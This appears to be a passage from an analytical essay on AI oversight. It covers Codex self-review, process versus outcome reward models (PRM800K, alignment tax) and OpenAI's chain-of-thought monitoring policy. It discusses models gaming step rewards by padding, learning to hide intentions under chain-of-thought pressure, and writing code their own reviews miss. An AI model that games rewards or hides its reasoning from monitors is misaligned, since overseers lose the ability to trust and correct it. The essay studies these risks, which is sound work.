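The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, and take this as a sign that AI-written code is not weakening oversight. It could do so because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The model might have the same blind spots in both roles, or learn to write code that its own reviews don't flag. If Codex introduces a bug and then misses it in review, there is no comment, so neither response rate changes. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this.

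Trębacz and colleagues tested recall, but only on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so the test would not include a kind of bug that both generations of reviewer overlook. They report that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, but they give no numbers and did not compare similar projects with and without the reviewer. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on it in this way.

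A test at the software company Datadog came closer to measuring missed bugs. Its engineers took changes that had passed human review and then contributed to incidents, and had Codex review them as if they were new. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined. That is a substantial number for an extra reviewer to catch, though it implies that most of the incidents would have happened anyway. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which may have made the comments look more useful than they would have at the time. The published result also covers only harmful changes, so it doesn't show how often Codex raised false alarms. And the source is a customer story, which OpenAI had every reason to select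 for a good result.

*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, July 2026) reports a test in which Codex had to find known violations of a project's own rules. It found 98% of them when it had the rules in writing and 58.3% when it did not. The test included harmless changes that Codex was supposed to leave alone, but it mainly measures how well Codex applies instructions, not how many unexpected bugs it finds. Srikanth also wrote that the number of changes proposed at OpenAI each week had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025, leaving human reviewers less time for each one. He still called Codex "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals.

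The AI already has more authority than that over security. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by Long Yue of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, called AI code review superhuman. He said that every change at OpenAI must pass an automated security scan, which can block the change without human involvement.

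## Process supervision: a comparison of reward models and the claim of a negative alignment tax

CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer comment on finished work. Process supervision, used in the 2023 mathematics study, gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. In its post, OpenAI claimed that process supervision had a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance lost by using an aligned method instead of an unaligned one, so a negative tax means the aligned method performs better.

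### How the two reward models learned

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. To train the outcome reward model, the researchers sampled 100 solutions to each problem, had a program label each one correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the answer key, and trained the reward model to predict the label. Some of these labels were misleading because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

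For the process reward model, labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. A neutral step might be valid but unhelpful. Labelers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. A reference solution might have biased them toward one route. The model learned to predict the label for each marked step.

Labelling steps only up to the first error made the comparison between process and outcome supervision fairer. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, and the step labels also locate the first one. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage and taken people longer.

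The researchers needed a single score for each solution, so they multiplied the model's probabilities that each step was correct. Suppose a solution has three steps, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.40 ≈ 0.38

A solution with 0.90 for all three steps scores 0.73 and ranks higher. One doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score, which makes sense in mathematics. Multiplying the probabilities also penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. The researchers tried the lowest step probability instead, which avoids this bias, but it changed the results by less than a percentage point.

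Many wrong solutions contain obvious errors, and labeling them does little to improve a reward model. The researchers therefore mostly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest process reward model, since the model's score for at least one step in each had to be wrong. They collected most of the labels this way, in ten rounds, and retrained the model between rounds. They gathered 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 of the labels after discarding quality checks and unfinished work. They published the whole dataset as PRM800K, and other researchers have trained reward models on it.

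### Results on MATH and on newer exams

The researchers tested both reward models with best-of-N, judging the chosen solutions by their final answers. They also tried majority voting, which picks the most common answer without a reward model. The MATH test used 500 problems, with 1,860 solutions per problem. The other tests used questions from recent American school exams (AP) and mathematics contests (AMC), with 100 solutions per question.

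| Test | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All newer exams | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the process reward model picked a correct solution to 29 more problems than the outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, a sign that it overrated some wrong ones. OpenAI also tested the models on newer exams, which came out after it had assembled the pretraining data, so memorized answers can't explain those results. The outcome reward model did worse than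 majority voting on all three AP exams.

The scores are now out of date, and only the difference between the methods is still of interest. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a larger model's solutions, solved 83.9% of the same 500 problems with a single attempt at each.

That difference was hard to interpret at first because the two reward models were trained on very different data. The outcome reward model was trained on randomly sampled solutions, roughly ten times as many as the process reward model. The process reward model's solutions were picked for being deceptive, and only about 14% of them reached the right answer. Training both on PRM800K would have handicapped the outcome reward model because so few of the solutions were correct. Grading against the answer key had also marked some solutions correct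 that were right only by luck.

Paying people for enough labels to separate these effects would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues instead used their large process reward model as the labeler and trained much smaller models, which had about 200 times less computing power behind their pretraining. They trained three reward models on the same solutions:

- One learned the large model's verdict on each step, up to the first error.
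- One learned only whether the large model had found any error.
- One learned only whether the final answer matched the key.

The reward model trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The model trained on whether a solution contained any error beat the one trained on the answer key, so solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning had made the answer-key model somewhat worse. Labels that showed where the error was improved results further.

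This is the paper's best evidence for process supervision. The researchers again checked the chosen solutions against the answer key, rather than having the large model grade them. Still, the large model's labels may have been more consistent than people's, which would make them easier to learn from.

### The earlier study that found little difference

Six months before OpenAI's post, DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported a different result on grade-school word problems. When an outcome reward model helped choose among solutions, 14.8% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for a process reward model with the same solver.

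Lightman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the amount of data. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, compared with 75,000 in the OpenAI training set. In OpenAI's small-scale test, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only when there was more of it. The amount of data is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI also used harder problems and a stronger model. Uesato and colleagues had also built their process reward model by further training their outcome reward model, which would tend to make the two alike.

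Uesato and colleagues had another explanation for the small gap. Their outcome reward model, trained without step labels, agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77%. They suspected that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the final answer. If so, outcome supervision had produced something close to a process reward model, though they warned that this might not happen outside mathematics.

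### Is the alignment tax negative?

Competition gives companies a reason to skip safety methods that make their models worse. A safety method that improves a model would remove that reason, and OpenAI hoped the result would encourage others to adopt process supervision. The argument holds only if process supervision both performs better and is safer, including outside mathematics.

The study showed that process supervision makes a reward model better at choosing among solutions, but not that it trains a better solver, because the researchers kept the solution-writing model fixed and did no reinforcement learning on it. They said so plainly in the paper, but in the post OpenAI wrote that it had trained a model to set a new record by rewarding each correct step, which most readers would take to mean the model that solved the problems. Uesato and colleagues had trained the solver and found no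 advantage in final answers, 12.9% of which were wrong after training with the process reward model and 12.7% with the outcome reward model. They had few step labels, so a larger experiment might have had a different result.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer, but they did not measure whether it is. They wrote that it rewards reasoning people have approved, whereas a final result is an imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and a model could learn to exploit the difference. The obvious thing to measure was how often the chosen solutions reached a right answer by wrong reasoning, but they did not report this.

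Uesato and colleagues measured how often a model's correct answers rested on at least one wrong step. The rate was 19.8% for a model trained purely on final answers and 11.4% for one trained to imitate human solutions. This supports the safety argument, though only for grade-school arithmetic. But when they used reward models to choose among the imitating model's solutions, the rate was 4.4% with outcome supervision and 3.5% with process supervision, a gap smaller than the disagreement between human raters. They listed other safety benefits, such as removing the incentive to manipulate whoever gives the feedback, as untested. Mathematics is also a poor place to test them, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer, whereas manipulating a user may well raise the user's rating.

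An alignment tax is the capability lost by using a safer method, and OpenAI's study set out to measure it. This is the best reply to the objection that the experiments were entirely about capability and that safety came in only by analogy. If there are independent reasons to think a method safer, the remaining question for a company is how the method affects capability.

The reply is fair but limited, because the labelers marked steps for mathematical correctness, and in mathematics correct steps are also the ones that lead to the answer. An alignment tax is most likely when a step would work but people would not accept it. A labeler who rejects such steps makes the system safer and possibly less effective, but labelers never face that choice with the problems in MATH.

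In both documents, OpenAI left open whether the result holds outside mathematics. It was slightly more careful in the post, where it claimed a negative tax "at least in the math domain". The chemistry and physics results are mildly encouraging, but most problems on those exams also have definite answers.

There is also the question of which cost to count. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates three:

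- a performance tax, when the aligned system is worse at some task;
- a development tax, meaning the researchers' time, computing power and human feedback that alignment requires;
- a time-to-deployment tax, the delay before a company can release the system.

Lightman and colleagues measured only performance. Both reward models chose from the same number of solutions, so neither had an advantage in computing power at that stage. The development tax was clearly positive, because process supervision needed about a million human judgments, while outcome supervision needed only a program and an answer key. The ten rounds of labeling and retraining must have taken time too, though the paper doesn't say how much.

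The researchers' partial answer was that, without an answer key, a person can establish that a solution is correct only by looking for its first mistake, so outcome and process labels would cost about the same. Scalable oversight is meant for that situation, and the development tax might nearly vanish there. The researchers also estimated from the small-scale test that labels on convincing solutions, most of which were wrong, were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random ones.

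### Step scores in the training of reasoning models

Lightman and colleagues called training the solver with reinforcement learning "a natural next step". Other researchers have since tried this, with mixed results. Much of this work concerns reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

DeepSeek's R1 was an early and influential example. For mathematics, code and logic, the company rewarded correct final answers and a required format, and used no learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Intermediate steps are also hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training will find ways to score well without reasoning well, so developers must keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek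 still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, the use OpenAI had tested, but considered the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It added that its own failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

Even the advantage in ranking may shrink as solvers improve. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find the first error in a mathematical solution, using a score that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B scored 83.5 and 83.7, although their training had rewarded answers rather than steps. The best dedicated process reward model scored 78.3, and a small one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. QwQ-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the best process reward model, so size does not explain its lead. Reasoning models may have benefited from being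 able to work through a solution before judging it.

Feng and colleagues then used that best process reward model to choose among the reasoning models' own solutions to competition problems, and it did about as well as majority voting. With 64 QwQ-32B solutions to each problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, both methods got 76.7% of the problems right. In 2023, OpenAI's process reward model had beaten majority voting by almost nine percentage points on the MATH benchmark.

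Step scores can still help in training if researchers use them sparingly. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with reinforcement learning and averaged their results over eight mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how accuracy changed with the reward.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
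| Final answer mixed with average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Final answer, plus credit for steps before the first error | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Adding the average step score made all three models worse. The successful method used the process reward model only to locate the first error in a failed solution, and gave partial credit for the work before that error. This is close to what OpenAI's labelers had done by hand. The model being trained still learned to get more credit by splitting its work into many tiny steps, until the researchers stopped rewarding the part just before the error.

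These findings complicate the 2023 safety argument that outcomes are a flawed measure of good behavior, which a model might exploit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as harder to game because they are checked against the truth, and finds step scores more vulnerable to padding with empty reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step scores without losing the reliability of checked answers. Outcome rewards have this advantage only when there is something reliable to check against. Without an answer key, a learned judge has to score the outcome too, and a model can also exploit that judge.

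### OpenAI's later policy on chains of thought

In the 2023 post, OpenAI said an important benefit of process supervision was that it "directly trains the model to produce" reasoning that people endorse. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned developers to be very careful about this kind of training. It advised against putting strong training pressure on a model's chain of thought, because the model may learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning alone so that people and other models could read it for signs of misbehavior. It acknowledged that light pressure could improve both performance and behavior, and hoped that researchers would find a safe way to apply it. Bowen Baker co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the 2025 advice.

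Two months earlier, DeepSeek had reported a different approach for R1. It judged the helpfulness of responses by the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but judged their harmlessness by the whole response, including the reasoning.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally departed from its own policy during part of the training of some released models, by letting the language models that graded these models' work see their chains of thought. OpenAI discovered this with a new system for detecting such grading, and concluded that it was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. The safety research group Redwood Research saw a draft and mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). Seeing the reasoning had made no easily measured difference to the grades, and a test of how much the reasoning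 reveals gave fairly constant results over the affected training. Redwood Research said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, but could not exclude subtler damage. It also noted that some of OpenAI's reassurances rested on evidence OpenAI had not shared. OpenAI treated the grading as an error to detect and prevent, which implies that the policy still stands.

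The later policy does not contradict the 2023 experiments. The reward models in that study ranked solutions that were already written, and the solver was not trained on the scores, so it could not adapt its reasoning to them. The 2025 warning came from experiments in which OpenAI penalized signs of intended cheating in programming tasks, not from a test of rewarding correct mathematics. A company could follow the policy and still reward correct steps in the solution that a reasoning model shows its user, as long as it did not reward or penalize the private chain of thought.

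OpenAI changed its mind about the purpose of chains of thought. In 2023 it wanted to train models to reason in ways people approve of, and expected this to make the reasoning easier to interpret. By 2025 it wanted to use the reasoning as evidence of what a model was doing. People's approval of the reasoning is a weak sign that it is honest if the model has learned to seek approval. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned in 2022 that the steps a model writes need not reflect the computation that produces its answer, particularly where the model might benefit from deception.
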